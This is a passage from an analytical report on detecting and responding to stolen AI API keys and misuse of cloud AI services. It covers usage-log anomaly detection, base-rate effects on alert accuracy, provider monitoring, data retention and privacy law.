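The detector combines the changes into a score. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to do this for AWS logs. In its example, an event gets 0.2 points if the account rarely uses that service, 0.15 if it rarely accesses that resource and 0.2 if the event is part of a burst. Errors and unusual programs add further points. An event needs at least 0.5 points to trigger an alert, so no single oddity is enough.

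Their example defines a burst as more than 50 events in five minutes. The invented company sends 20,000 requests a day, or about 69 every five minutes, so its normal traffic would count as one continuous burst. A limit that works for administrative actions can be useless for model calls, because programs send many more of them.

If the company's daily spending follows a bell curve, an alert level three standard deviations above average, or $3,200, will trigger a false alarm on about one day in 740. Lowering the level to $2,800 would catch smaller thefts but trigger a false alarm about every 44 days.

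Finally, a person reviews the alert. The log can show that 50,000 requests came from a new address, but the reviewer usually has to ask the key's owner whether the requests were permitted.

### Fixed rules, baselines and learned detectors

A fixed rule applies the same test to every key. Elastic's *Potential Denial of Azure OpenAI ML Service* describes one that flags frequent, large requests to OpenAI models on Azure. Fixed rules are easy to understand and work from the first day, but a limit high enough for a bank would miss a theft large enough to ruin a three-person team.

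Some fixed rules work very well, though. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reports that Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google Cloud keys on public websites. Developers had put many of them there for services such as maps, which was safe under the guidance at the time. When someone later enabled Gemini, Google's family of AI models, in the same project, the old keys could use it too. If a company knows a key is only for maps, a rule that flags any AI call would catch the first stolen request. The company could also restrict the key to maps, which would prevent the theft.

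A statistical baseline describes normal use for each key or model. A detector in Palo Alto Networks' *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services* builds its baseline from 30 days of logs and then looks for a spike in requests within ten minutes. ("Denial of wallet" means running up somebody's bill on purpose.) The disadvantage is that a new key has no history to compare its first weeks with.

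Some detectors learn more complicated patterns from past logs. Nandan and colleagues treat a log as a network in which each event links an account to a resource, such as a storage folder. Their program learns which links are likely and flags unlikely ones. It updates its memory as events arrive, so it can adapt to a new employee or project without retraining.

If a theft continues for long enough, or began before the training period, a detector that adapts will include the thief's activity in its baseline of normal use. Nandan and colleagues partly address this by training their program to treat certain warning signs, such as refused access, as suspicious however often they occur. This doesn't help when the thief's requests succeed and look like the owner's.

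### What the large clouds offer

AWS sells a detector for this purpose. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, it flags model calls from an IP address, or to a model, that is unusual for that identity or account. It also flags token volumes far from the baseline, but AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* gives those alerts a low severity by default, so a busy security team may look at them last.

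The customer has to enable AI Protection. It was still in preview in July 2026, according to Classmethod's *[Update] GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services* (2026). Once enabled, it collects records of model calls automatically, so the customer apparently doesn't have to set up logging first.

Microsoft's security monitoring product, Defender for Cloud, has similar alerts. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* describes one alert for request volumes that don't fit a resource's past use and another for changes in access, such as new IP ranges or a different way of logging in. Microsoft warns that valid requests can trigger the second. The document also lists fixed rules, including one for requests through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses. An earlier version required customers to switch on the plan for AI workloads, according to Microsoft's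 guide *Enable threat protection for AI workloads (preview)*.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) says that the company's Security Command Center detects unusual patterns in API use. It also advises customers to set up alerts for spikes in calls. That advice concerns stolen data, but the same kind of alert could catch someone running models with a stolen key. Google also told The Hacker News that it now detects and blocks attempts to use Gemini with leaked keys. This doesn't require a baseline of normal use, but it works only if Google learns of the leak.

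Customers can't fully check how these products reach their conclusions. *Graph Neural Network Based Adaptive Threat Detection* (2025) criticises the closed design of the AWS and Microsoft detectors, which makes their scores hard to interpret. AWS gives some explanation with certain GuardDuty alerts, including how often the user normally does something (frequently, a few times a month or less than once a month). That is probably enough for an owner who only needs to recognise the activity, but not for a regulator who wants to know how many thefts the product misses.

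Providers could run a basic check on every account instead of relying on customers to turn it on. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* reports a similar practice at some AI companies, which detect abuse, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards to limit the damage.

### Loud theft and quiet theft

A thief who spends $5,000 a day on the hypothetical company's key raises its daily spending by 12.5 standard deviations, which would exceed any sensible alert threshold.

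A second thief spends only $200 a day, which is half a standard deviation. The company's own spending differs from its average by more than that on most days. With the alert level at $3,200, the theft raises the chance of an alarm on a given day from about 0.14 percent to 0.6 percent, so it would take more than five months on average to trigger one.

Adding up several days makes the quiet theft easier to see, because the stolen amount grows in proportion to the number of days while the standard deviation, as in a total of many keys, grows only with the square root:

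**size of the theft in standard deviations = (daily theft ÷ 400) × √days**

After 30 days the thief has spent $6,000, about 2.7 times the standard deviation of total honest spending over the same period (about $2,190).

| Theft per day | After 1 day | After 30 days | Days needed to add 3 standard deviations | Stolen by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 12.5 | 68 | 1 | $5,000 |
| $1,000 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 2 | $2,000 |
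| $200 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 36 | $7,200 |

The quiet theft could end up costing the company more than the loud one, because it lasts longer before anyone notices.

A detector should therefore use several time windows. A ten-minute window is useful against a burst like the one CrowdStrike documented, with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, compared with about 28 for the invented company. But it could easily miss the thief who spends $5,000 a day, or about $35 every ten minutes. A daily total would catch that thief, and a monthly total has a reasonable chance of catching the quiet one. Each extra window also adds another chance of a false alarm.

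Where requests come from can be evidence of a stolen key, as well as how many there are. At ten cents a request, the quiet thief sends about 2,000 requests a day. If the company's program has only ever run on one server, even a single request from somewhere else is suspicious, however little it costs. This evidence is much weaker for a company whose employees travel or use outside coding tools that call the model from the toolmaker's servers.

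Microsoft points out that prompts sent to run up a bill often look harmless, but that a history of the application's behaviour can still reveal them. This is an important advantage of key logs over content checks, and it is greatest for thefts that depart most from the application's usual behaviour.

### When normal use keeps changing

The figure of 2.7 standard deviations depends on three assumptions: the company's normal use stays the same, each day's spending is independent of the others, and the detector uses the true average.

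In practice, the detector has to estimate the average from past logs. If it compares this month's total with last month's, both totals contain random variation, and the standard deviation of the difference is about $3,100. The quiet theft then amounts to 1.9 standard deviations instead of 2.7. A longer history would reduce this error, but only if the company's use a year ago is still a good guide to its use now.

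Busy days also tend to cluster. If the correlation between days' spending is 0.5 for adjacent days and halves with each additional day apart, the theft's signal falls to about 1.6 standard deviations, even when the detector knows the true average.

Growth is the most serious problem. A 10 percent rise in the company's own use adds $200 a day to its bill, exactly as much as the quiet thief adds. Volume alone can't distinguish the two, however long the monitoring continues. Adjusting a detector for expected growth reduces false alarms, but the detector can also then classify a theft as growth.

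Many companies are adding AI to their products for the first time, so their use can change much faster than this. Automated agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, can also cause sudden surges. If an employee starts an agent on a large, legitimate job in the evening, the account's volume may rise, its timing may change and perhaps its model too. Unit 42 says many providers don't limit how many tokens an account can use, because they want to avoid interrupting work that is hard to predict.

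Owners can make the baseline more reliable by giving each program its own key. A customer-service program probably has a steady daily pattern, while a researcher's experiments don't. If both use the same key, the experiments add noise that could hide a thief's use of it. Owners can also enter planned changes, such as a launch, into the detector so that it accounts for the rise in usage.

A thief who holds many keys can spread the stolen use thinly across them, which weakens every test that looks at one key at a time. Providers would then need to compare addresses across accounts, as in the earlier example of the 12 stolen keys.

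### A million keys, 100 of them stolen

Even a detector that is right about most keys can produce alerts that are nearly all wrong. Suppose thieves are using 100 of a provider's million active keys, and the detector flags 95 percent of the stolen keys and 1 percent of the others. It would flag 95 stolen keys and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

The detector flags 95 stolen keys. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 honest ones, which is 9,999. Of the 10,094 alerts, about 0.9 percent are right. The general formula is:

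**share of alerts that are right = (stolen keys × detection rate) ÷ (stolen keys × detection rate + honest keys × false positive rate)**

People who ignore how rare stolen keys are trust such alerts far too much, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Catching all 100 stolen keys would raise the share of correct alerts to only 1 percent. Reducing false positives helps much more.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Thefts caught | Share of alerts that are right |
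|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 95 | 90% |

The false positive rate has to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for about half of the alerts to be correct. Assuming each alert takes ten minutes to review, the provider would need about 210 people working eight hours to review one round of alerts at a 1 percent false positive rate, compared with about four people at 1 in 10,000.

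Running the detector every day lowers the share of correct alerts. The provider would revoke most of the stolen keys after the first round, so later rounds would find mainly new thefts, while honest customers would keep triggering false alerts at the same rate. With ten newly stolen keys a day, only about one alert in a thousand would involve a stolen key.

Axelsson worked through a similar problem for a small office network that produced a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records. If the detector caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be right. At 1 in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2 percent.

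Axelsson also doubted that people would tolerate even one false alarm for every real one. Research on operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would already distrust the device at that rate. If this is also true of people reviewing AI accounts, a provider would need a false positive rate well below 1 in 10,000. But Axelsson found no such experiments in computer security, and reviewers might tolerate more false alarms because sending a customer a quick message is much easier than stopping a paper mill.

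Axelsson noted that his calculation fits stolen identities less well, because someone using another person's account may leave many more than ten records. The thief in the invented example leaves 50,000 a day. A detector should combine these records and classify the key as a whole. If it classified each request separately, a million keys each sending 20,000 requests a day would require 20 billion decisions daily, and a false positive rate of 1 percent would produce 200 million false alarms.

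The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many keys are stolen, which nobody knows. At the original error rates, about 9 percent of alerts would be correct if 1,000 keys were stolen instead of 100, and about 0.1 percent if only ten were.

### Making the alerts more useful

The provider can require a second sign of theft before raising an alert. Suppose a test for unfamiliar addresses catches 80 percent of stolen keys and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate ones. If its errors are independent of the first test's, alerting only when both tests flag a key catches 76 stolen keys and flags about 100 legitimate ones, so 43 percent of alerts are correct.

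The two tests' errors probably aren't independent, because a company that launches a product may both send more requests and add new servers to handle them. If the second test also flags one in ten of the legitimate keys flagged by the first, there will be about 1,000 false alarms, and only 7 percent of alerts will be right. That is still much better than the first test's 0.9 percent, but the provider will miss 19 thefts that the first test alone would have caught.

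Waiting before acting on a signal can also help. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly when intruders are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that include a waiting time. For stolen AI keys, the right waiting time would depend on how fast the bill is rising. Waiting a day to confirm the $200 theft costs the owner another $200, but some of the victims who used Google's services lost more than $100,000 in a day.

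The provider can also review the most expensive cases first. Thefts that run up large bills would then be near the top of the list even if there were 10,000 alerts, though the provider might never get to the smaller ones.

Another solution is to send the alert to the key's owner, which seems a better use of a cheap but inaccurate detector than having the provider investigate each case. With a false positive rate of 1 percent a day, a company with one key would get three or four false alarms a year. Its staff could manage that many, and they would often know at once that a launch explained the increase in usage. However, they could still learn to ignore the alerts, since very few would be real, and the alerts don't help if nobody at the company reads them.

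### What researchers have measured

We found no detection rate for stolen AI keys from providers or independent researchers, though one may exist. The closest published evidence is about other kinds of intrusion.

Nandan and colleagues, all of CrowdStrike, tested their learned detector on 60 days of AWS logs from five organisations. They trained it on the first 95 percent of each log and tested it on roughly the last three days. For comparison, they ran the points system described earlier, which they call rule-based although it also uses each account's past activity. A security expert then rated the risk of everything either system flagged.

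| All five organisations added together | Learned detector | Rule-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,066 | 3,358 |
| Rated as no security risk | 942 (88%) | 3,282 (98%) |
| Rated medium risk or higher | 10 | 1 |

The learned detector did clearly better, raising fewer than a third as many alerts and catching more of the serious ones. It reduced about 1.2 million events to 1,066 alerts, but nearly nine in ten of those were still harmless because malicious events are so rare in real logs (the base-rate problem).

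The improvement also differed between organisations. The ten more serious alerts came from only two of the five organisations, and at one organisation the learned detector raised 22 alerts while the rules raised 4. Nandan and colleagues mention in their summary a reduction from "thousands" of alerts to about one an hour, but the rule-based system raised only about 36 an hour even at the largest organisation, so the improvement over traditional methods is smaller than it sounds.

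The test can't show how many attacks either system missed, because the expert looked only at flagged events. Nandan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that users regularly check a random sample of unflagged events. They also relied on one expert's judgment. It would be more informative to add simulated theft to real logs, with the owners' consent, and count how much of it a detector finds.

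The detector missed a medium-risk deletion of a storage folder because the same account had recently done other things with that folder, which made the deletion look routine. A thief using a stolen key to call a model the company already uses would be hard to detect for the same reason, since both the account and the resource would be familiar. Detection would have to rely on where the calls came from and how many there were.

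Older tests were also discouraging. Axelsson compared the available results from the 1990s and found that several detectors had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his example could tolerate. In one group of results, every anomaly detector had a false alarm rate at least ten times too high, while some of the best systems of other kinds came close to his target. In a test for the US military, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the system. Computing has changed too much since then for the exact figures to apply to cloud keys.

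Future reports of detection rates for stolen AI keys should include how heavily the thieves used them. Suppose that thieves spend $5,000 a day on each of ten stolen keys and $200 a day on each of the other 90, and that legitimate spending on every key follows the invented company's pattern. On the first day, an alert level of three standard deviations on daily spending would catch all ten of the larger thefts but, on average, fewer than one of the smaller ones. The detection rate would be 100 percent for the larger thefts, under 1 percent for the smaller ones and about 11 percent overall. A company that tested only the larger thefts could truthfully advertise a 100 percent detection rate.

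Evidence on delay is just as limited. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) says that investigators need hours or days to get from the first signal to a confident conclusion. The records usually exist, but someone has to reconstruct what happened from thousands of separate events, nearly all under valid identities. For a theft costing $100,000 a day, most of the damage could happen during that reconstruction.

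An intruder who doesn't run up an obvious bill can keep access far longer. Google Cloud's report describes an espionage group linked to Iran that kept access to a victim for over two years, using stolen login details for a private network as well as its own malware. In another case, an intruder in late 2025 used AWS keys that had probably leaked in 2022. These are striking cases rather than averages, and neither involved stolen AI use, but they show that a stolen credential can remain useful for years.

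### The comparison with cryptocurrency mining

Before LLMjacking, criminals often used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, earning digital coins by doing large amounts of calculation. This is called cryptojacking, and the victim pays for the computing, as in LLMjacking. Jamie Collier of Google described LLMjacking as the new cryptocurrency mining, according to Infor.pl, and Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking from now on.

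LLMjacking can run up charges faster than cryptocurrency mining. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google contrasting the "gradual resource consumption" of mining with the large spikes that LLMjacking can cause within hours. This suggests that a spending alert should catch a typical LLMjacking case sooner. However, Google was comparing the speed of the charges, not how often anyone detects either crime, and its comparison leaves out thieves who keep their AI use low enough to avoid a spike.

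Stolen use of a hosted model that charges by the token is easier to detect than cryptomining in one respect, because every request adds to the bill. A miner can use spare capacity on machines the owner already rents, so the bill may not change.

Cryptocurrency mining is easier to recognise as misuse than AI use is. Most companies never mine, so a provider that finds mining on an ordinary company's machine has good reason to suspect an intruder. AI use is very weak evidence of an intruder when the company uses AI itself. A mining detector's high accuracy would therefore not carry over to stolen AI keys, because workload classification can't separate a thief's requests from the owner's.

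The comparison with cryptocurrency mining works best for companies that don't use AI, like some of the victims Mandiant helped, because any model call on their accounts is as suspicious as mining. It also works fairly well when an intruder rents machines in a victim's name, since the provider can look for new machines whether they are used for AI or mining.

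## Checking prompts and outputs for harmful use

A usage log can show that somebody is using a company's key at night from an unfamiliar address, but not what they are asking the model to do. A provider has to check the prompts and outputs for that. Most content checks look for signs of harmful use, such as requests for malware or scam messages. Because these checks don't depend on who holds the key, they can catch a dishonest employee whose usage looks normal, but they miss a thief who uses a stolen key for something harmless.

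### Two methods and four cases

The two methods give different results for the four earlier combinations of user and purpose.

| Case | Usage log | Content check |
|---|---|---|
| An employee summarises sales reports on the company's key | No alert, unless the employee's use is unusually heavy | No alert |
| An employee plans a fraud on the company's key | Probably no alert | Alert, if the prompts reveal the fraud |
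| A stranger writes school essays on a stolen key | Alert, if the volume or source changes enough | No alert |
| A stranger writes scam messages on a stolen key | Alert, if the volume or source changes enough | Alert, if the prompts reveal the scam |

Suppose thieves are using 100 stolen keys, 20 of them for harmful purposes. A content check that catches 90 percent of harmful use would flag 18 keys. A usage detector that catches 60 percent of thefts would flag 60. If their errors are independent, the two together would flag about 67 keys, made up of 19 of the 20 used for harmful purposes but only 48 of the other 80.

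When a content alert flags scam messages sent with a company's key, the provider still has to work out whether an employee or a thief wrote them. The subject can be a clue, since a company that has only ever summarised customer complaints is unlikely to start writing malware. In principle, harmless requests that are unusual for that company, such as school essays, could also suggest that its key was stolen. But to notice them, the provider would have to record what every customer normally writes about, which is far more intrusive than looking for a few forbidden subjects.

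Content checks are more likely to detect a thief who resells access, because a forbidden request from any one of the many customers can raise an alert. If those customers send 50,000 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, a check that catches only a tenth of the harmful requests would still raise about five alerts a day.

### A monitoring design from 2020

Javadi and colleagues proposed a general design for detecting misuse of AI services. Their examples come from face and object recognition, but most of the design also fits language models. The last column of the table adds the equivalents for language models.

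| Information the provider could use | Example for face recognition | Equivalent for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Request metadata | Time, IP address, size of the input | The same, plus the number of tokens |
| Request and response | A photo and the faces found in it | The prompt and the output |
| By-products of processing | A numerical description of a face | A safety program's score for the prompt |
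| Derived data | A profile of the customer's typical use | The same |

A component called the Audit Informer collects this information. A second component, the Misuse Detector, compares it with a set of indicators and raises an alert when one matches.

Some indicators describe known risks. Repeated attempts to find one person's face in images from different places could mean a customer is tracking that person. A customer that looks for both faces and placards in the same images might be screening a protest. Other indicators rely on anomaly detection, which compares a customer's usage with its own past usage or with that of other customers.

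An indicator often only suggests possible misuse, so Javadi and colleagues want a provider to review the case before drawing conclusions. Because the key may be stolen, the reviewer should ask both whether the use is harmful and whether the account's owner permitted it.

The indicators also differ in how much the provider has to see. It can count requests from metadata alone, but it has to analyse the images to look for placards. Javadi and colleagues presented a concept and did not test it, so they report no detection rates.

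### What model companies find

Model companies now run similar systems. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes leads coming from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators review the activity, try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts. Anthropic then uses the findings to improve its classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as permitted and forbidden.

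The most detailed figures concern cyberattacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts, but the analysis doesn't give separate figures for each. It covers only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the total number of such bans was higher. The share of accounts rated medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

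Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026) and 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). Neither figure measures harmful use. The two totals also may not count the same things, because the 2026 total includes accounts that broke the terms of service or the rules on where Anthropic offers Claude, while the 2025 page mentions only the usage policy.

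The 2026 total works out to about 63,000 bans a day. If a person spent ten minutes on each, Anthropic would need about 1,300 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Software presumably makes most of these decisions, and investigators study a small minority of cases closely.

Other companies' reports are harder to compare. OpenAI (2025) reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, but one network can contain any number of accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes disabling accounts that misused Gemini but gives no total.

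Some published cases began with an outside tip. OpenAI started investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates Russian influence. In both cases, the company's content checks were evidently not enough on their own. One reason may be that a provider sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom confined to one platform, and that the people behind it may use several AI models.

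Harmful requests can also look ordinary. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers most commonly use AI as everyone else does, for research and solving technical problems. A request to find flaws in a program might come from its developer or from someone planning to attack it. For this reason, Anthropic runs a verification programme that lets security professionals keep using its models for some work it would otherwise restrict. But if someone stole a verified security company's key, the thief's requests would appear to come from a customer with permission.

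### Harmful campaigns on stolen keys

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several attackers who used stolen keys for harmful purposes. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking activist relied entirely on stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

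In both cases, either a content check or a usage log could have revealed the activity, yet the attackers used stolen access for weeks. These periods don't show how quickly Anthropic's checks work, because an alert may come well before an investigation ends. The cases are also unusual, since Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new.

Because the provider's records name the key's owner, a content check may identify a cyberattack correctly and still point to the wrong company.

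Google warns that resellers can hide individual users' patterns from safety monitoring by combining many keys behind one address. A provider can still judge each prompt separately, but it may not be able to tell which prompts came from the same person. Google suggests that providers use network data to find these resellers.

### Keeping logs only after an alert

Storing every prompt in case it later proves important would expose a lot of honest customers' data. In *Position*, written at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest a more limited approach. They argue that testing models before release is no longer enough, because people can make a finished model more capable by adding tools or giving it more computing power for each answer. Governments and companies may therefore also need to monitor how people use models in the cloud.

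For models that a provider runs on a managed platform, one proposal is an automated first filter for particular kinds of serious misuse, such as work on dangerous pathogens. The provider would keep and inspect the relevant logs only if the filter raised an alert.

The filter would need high precision, meaning that most of its alerts are correct. Suppose a provider handles a billion prompts a day, 1,000 of which involve this kind of misuse, and the filter catches 80 percent of those 1,000.

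| False positive rate | Harmful prompts kept | Harmless prompts kept | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800 | About 100,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 800 | About 1,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | About 100 | 89% |

Even if the provider kept only 1 in 10,000 prompts, nearly all of those would be harmless, and the people who wrote them might reasonably object to a stranger reading them.

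Goemans and colleagues also consider looking for unusually heavy inference. In principle, this could expose easily misused tasks that benefit from a lot of computing, such as searching code for security flaws. However, they doubt that such use is, or will remain, unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice. Their doubt seems justified because honest companies also run AI agents on large programming jobs. A thief's heavy use may stand out against the past use of a small company's key, but that would be evidence of theft rather than harmful use.

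They think the methods are most promising in combination. If the filter raised an alert and computing use rose sharply at the same time, the provider might have grounds to inspect selected logs. They would make an exception when the activity fits the legitimate work of a verified user. However, a thief with a vaccine laboratory's key could qualify for this exception, because questions about pathogens would fit the laboratory's work. Before applying it, the provider should also check whether the requests came from the laboratory's usual systems, and ask the laboratory if they didn't.

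Goemans and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, and they say nobody has investigated its commercial, technical and legal feasibility in depth. If the provider kept nothing before the first alert, an investigator couldn't see the prompts that led up to it.

### Prompts that the provider doesn't keep

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. Approved customers can have their content excluded.

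Under zero data retention, the strictest arrangement, OpenAI does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and its staff can't review them. Automated checks still run during processing, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing checks assess each interaction separately. Some serious risks only become visible across several interactions, such as when someone divides a harmful project into steps that each look innocent.

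Human review matters too. Microsoft warns customers that detection may be less accurate when it modifies abuse monitoring and nobody reviews the content.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether to require data retention for these checks. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for business customers who want to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI believes it can avoid such a requirement with Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers in August 2026. The system would look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying data.

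If this works as intended, OpenAI could detect misuse that develops over several interactions and keep its promise to customers. But a safety signal is weaker evidence than the text. When a company says someone stole its key, an investigator with stored prompts can look for differences in subject, language or style between the company's requests and the thief's. With only a safety signal, the investigator has to rely on the key log.

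If a provider keeps prompts for 30 days and the owner of a stolen key notices the theft after 45, the provider will have already deleted the prompts from the first 15 days. The account's retention settings would also apply to the thief, so the owner of a zero-retention account may never find out what the thief wrote.

### Rented machines

Content checks don't cover a model that a customer or thief runs on a rented machine, because no model company receives the prompts. Workload classification may show that the machine is running a model, but not what users are asking it.

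Cloud companies could technically inspect more than they do, at least on ordinary machines. Heim and colleagues report that providers will not access customer data without permission unless they need it to keep the cluster working or the law compels them. Companies typically audit their employees' access to customer data. Heim and colleagues reject requiring direct access to customers' code and data to verify how those customers use AI.

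Confidential computing is meant to keep data secret even from the company that owns the machine. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted data inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator can't look into. Nvidia's H100 chip and some data-centre processors from AMD and Intel support this, and cloud companies increasingly offer it.

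The same technology could let customers prove facts about their work without showing their data. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company ran an approved safety test on its model:

1. The company loads the model and the test program into the protected area.
2. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short code that would change if anyone altered it.
3. The test runs, and the hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the result.
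4. The regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved test.

The regulator learns the result but doesn't see the model or any other data. A customer might also prove that it did or did not use a particular dataset for training, or run an agreed content filter inside the protected area and let only the alerts out. Goemans and colleagues think content monitoring of rented machines might need such advances. Even with them, they question whether monitoring at the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

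Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. Proofs about training were less developed than proofs about tests of finished models, and one proposed method for checking training data still required the customer to share sensitive information.

Such a proof would also do little to reveal theft, because it could show that an approved program ran on a genuine chip but not who started the program. A thief who ran an approved program on a victim's account would produce a valid proof.

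### Privacy objections and replies

Javadi and colleagues expect some customers to refuse monitoring because their work is commercially sensitive. Prompts may contain secrets of a law firm's clients or describe a product a company hasn't announced. A promise that the provider's employees won't misuse the text may not satisfy these customers, because they don't want anyone outside their company to have it.

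Under the EU's GDPR, a provider that decides why and how to monitor personal data is probably responsible for that processing and needs a legal basis for it. The rules are stricter for special categories of data, such as health and political opinions. Javadi and colleagues think explicit consent from the people concerned would probably be the only legal basis available for processing such data.

But a provider can't ask for consent until it knows whom the data is about, and it can't find out without processing the data. Consent from the customer wouldn't solve this, because when the invented company uses a model to summarise complaints, the personal details are about the people who complained. Since the provider can't know in advance which prompts contain such details, it may have to treat large amounts of data as if all of it were sensitive.

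In 2020, Javadi and colleagues also warned that providers could lose their protection from liability for what customers do if they actively monitored them, which gave providers a reason to "play dumb". The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced those liability rules, and a provider no longer loses protection merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith. It is still unclear how far that protection covers a company that runs an AI model instead of just storing customers' files.

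Supporters of monitoring can point to three ways to limit the intrusion: a targeted filter reduces the number of prompts anyone keeps, automated review keeps employees from reading most of them, and short retention limits how much a data breach could expose. These are good replies to customers who worry about secrecy, but weaker replies to the GDPR objection, because the law covers almost any operation on personal data, including an automated one. Even the most selective filter has to process every prompt to decide which to keep.

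Javadi and colleagues suggest that a law requiring monitoring could remove the need for explicit consent to process special-category data. The GDPR allows such processing for reasons of substantial public interest if a law provides suitable safeguards. Legislators would have to decide which kinds of harm justify checking everyone's prompts. The case is much stronger for pathogens than for minor breaches of a company's terms of service.

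Stolen keys make the privacy problem worse, because the owner's prompts and the thief's are in the same log. If a content alert led someone to inspect a full day's prompts in the invented example, 20,000 of the 70,000, or about 29 percent, would belong to the victim company and contain its customers' complaints. With the quieter thief, who sends only 2,000 requests a day, the company's share would be 91 percent.

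The provider can avoid reading some of the company's own prompts by checking the key log first. If the thief's requests come from a different address, the reviewer can start with those and leave the company's prompts unopened. If they come through the company's own server, the log may not distinguish them from the company's requests, and the provider should ask the company for help before reading further, unless there is an immediate danger.

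## Stopping the use and finding the user after an alert

An alert limits the victim's losses only if someone with the authority to revoke the key sees it, decides that it is real and revokes the key. Revoking makes the key invalid, so the provider refuses further requests that use it. The owner then has to find any other access the intruder created. Tracing the person responsible usually comes much later, if at all.

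### What each minute costs

The victim's loss depends on how fast the thief spends and how long the theft lasts:

**loss = rate of use × (time to detect + time to revoke)**

In Google's case of nearly $1 million in under eight hours, the thief spent about $2,000 a minute, assuming all the charges arose in that period. The table uses assumed response times to compare that theft with the one at the invented company, where the thief spends about $3.50 a minute.

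| Response | Time to detect | Time to revoke | Loss at $2,000 a minute | Loss at $5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live alert, staff on duty | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | $30,000 | $52 |
| Billing page five hours late, staff on duty | 5 hours | 10 minutes | $620,000 | $1,080 |
| Live alert at night, nobody reads it until morning | 5 minutes | 6 hours | $730,000 | $1,270 |

The last row shows why a fast detector isn't enough. The detector raises the alarm within five minutes, but the victim loses more than a victim who has somebody watching a slow billing page.

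A daily billing alert would usually come too late for a theft as fast as Google's. If the provider checks spending once every 24 hours and an eight-hour theft starts at a random time, the check falls during the theft one time in three. If the billing figures are five hours old, the check has to fall in the last three hours of the theft to show any stolen charges, and the chance drops to one in eight.

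An automatic spending cap refuses requests once charges reach a set amount, without waiting for a person to respond. A thief spending $2,000 a minute would reach a $10,000 daily cap in five minutes. But if the cap relied on billing figures that were five hours late, the thief could spend another $600,000 before it took effect. Providers already count tokens as they serve each request, so a much faster cap should be technically possible.

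A cap works less well against slower thefts. Suppose the invented company sets one at $3,200 a day. The company and the thief together spend $7,000 a day, so they reach the cap after about 11 hours. By then the thief has spent about $2,300, and the company has no service for the other 13 hours. The quiet thief who spends $200 a day would rarely trigger the cap.

### Finding the rest of the intruder's access

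An old key remains valid until someone revokes it at the provider, according to menow.fr's *Des accès à l'IA volés puis revendus*. A programmer might put a new key into the company's software and wrongly assume that the old one has stopped working.

The intruder may also have other means of access. Google's investigators found that some intruders had created extra accounts to keep their access, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills, according to Help Net Security. TechRadar reports that another intruder kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts. In the case CrowdStrike documented, the intruder used a long-term key to obtain temporary credentials, according to Business Standard. In such cases, an owner who cancelled only the original key might see the charges continue.

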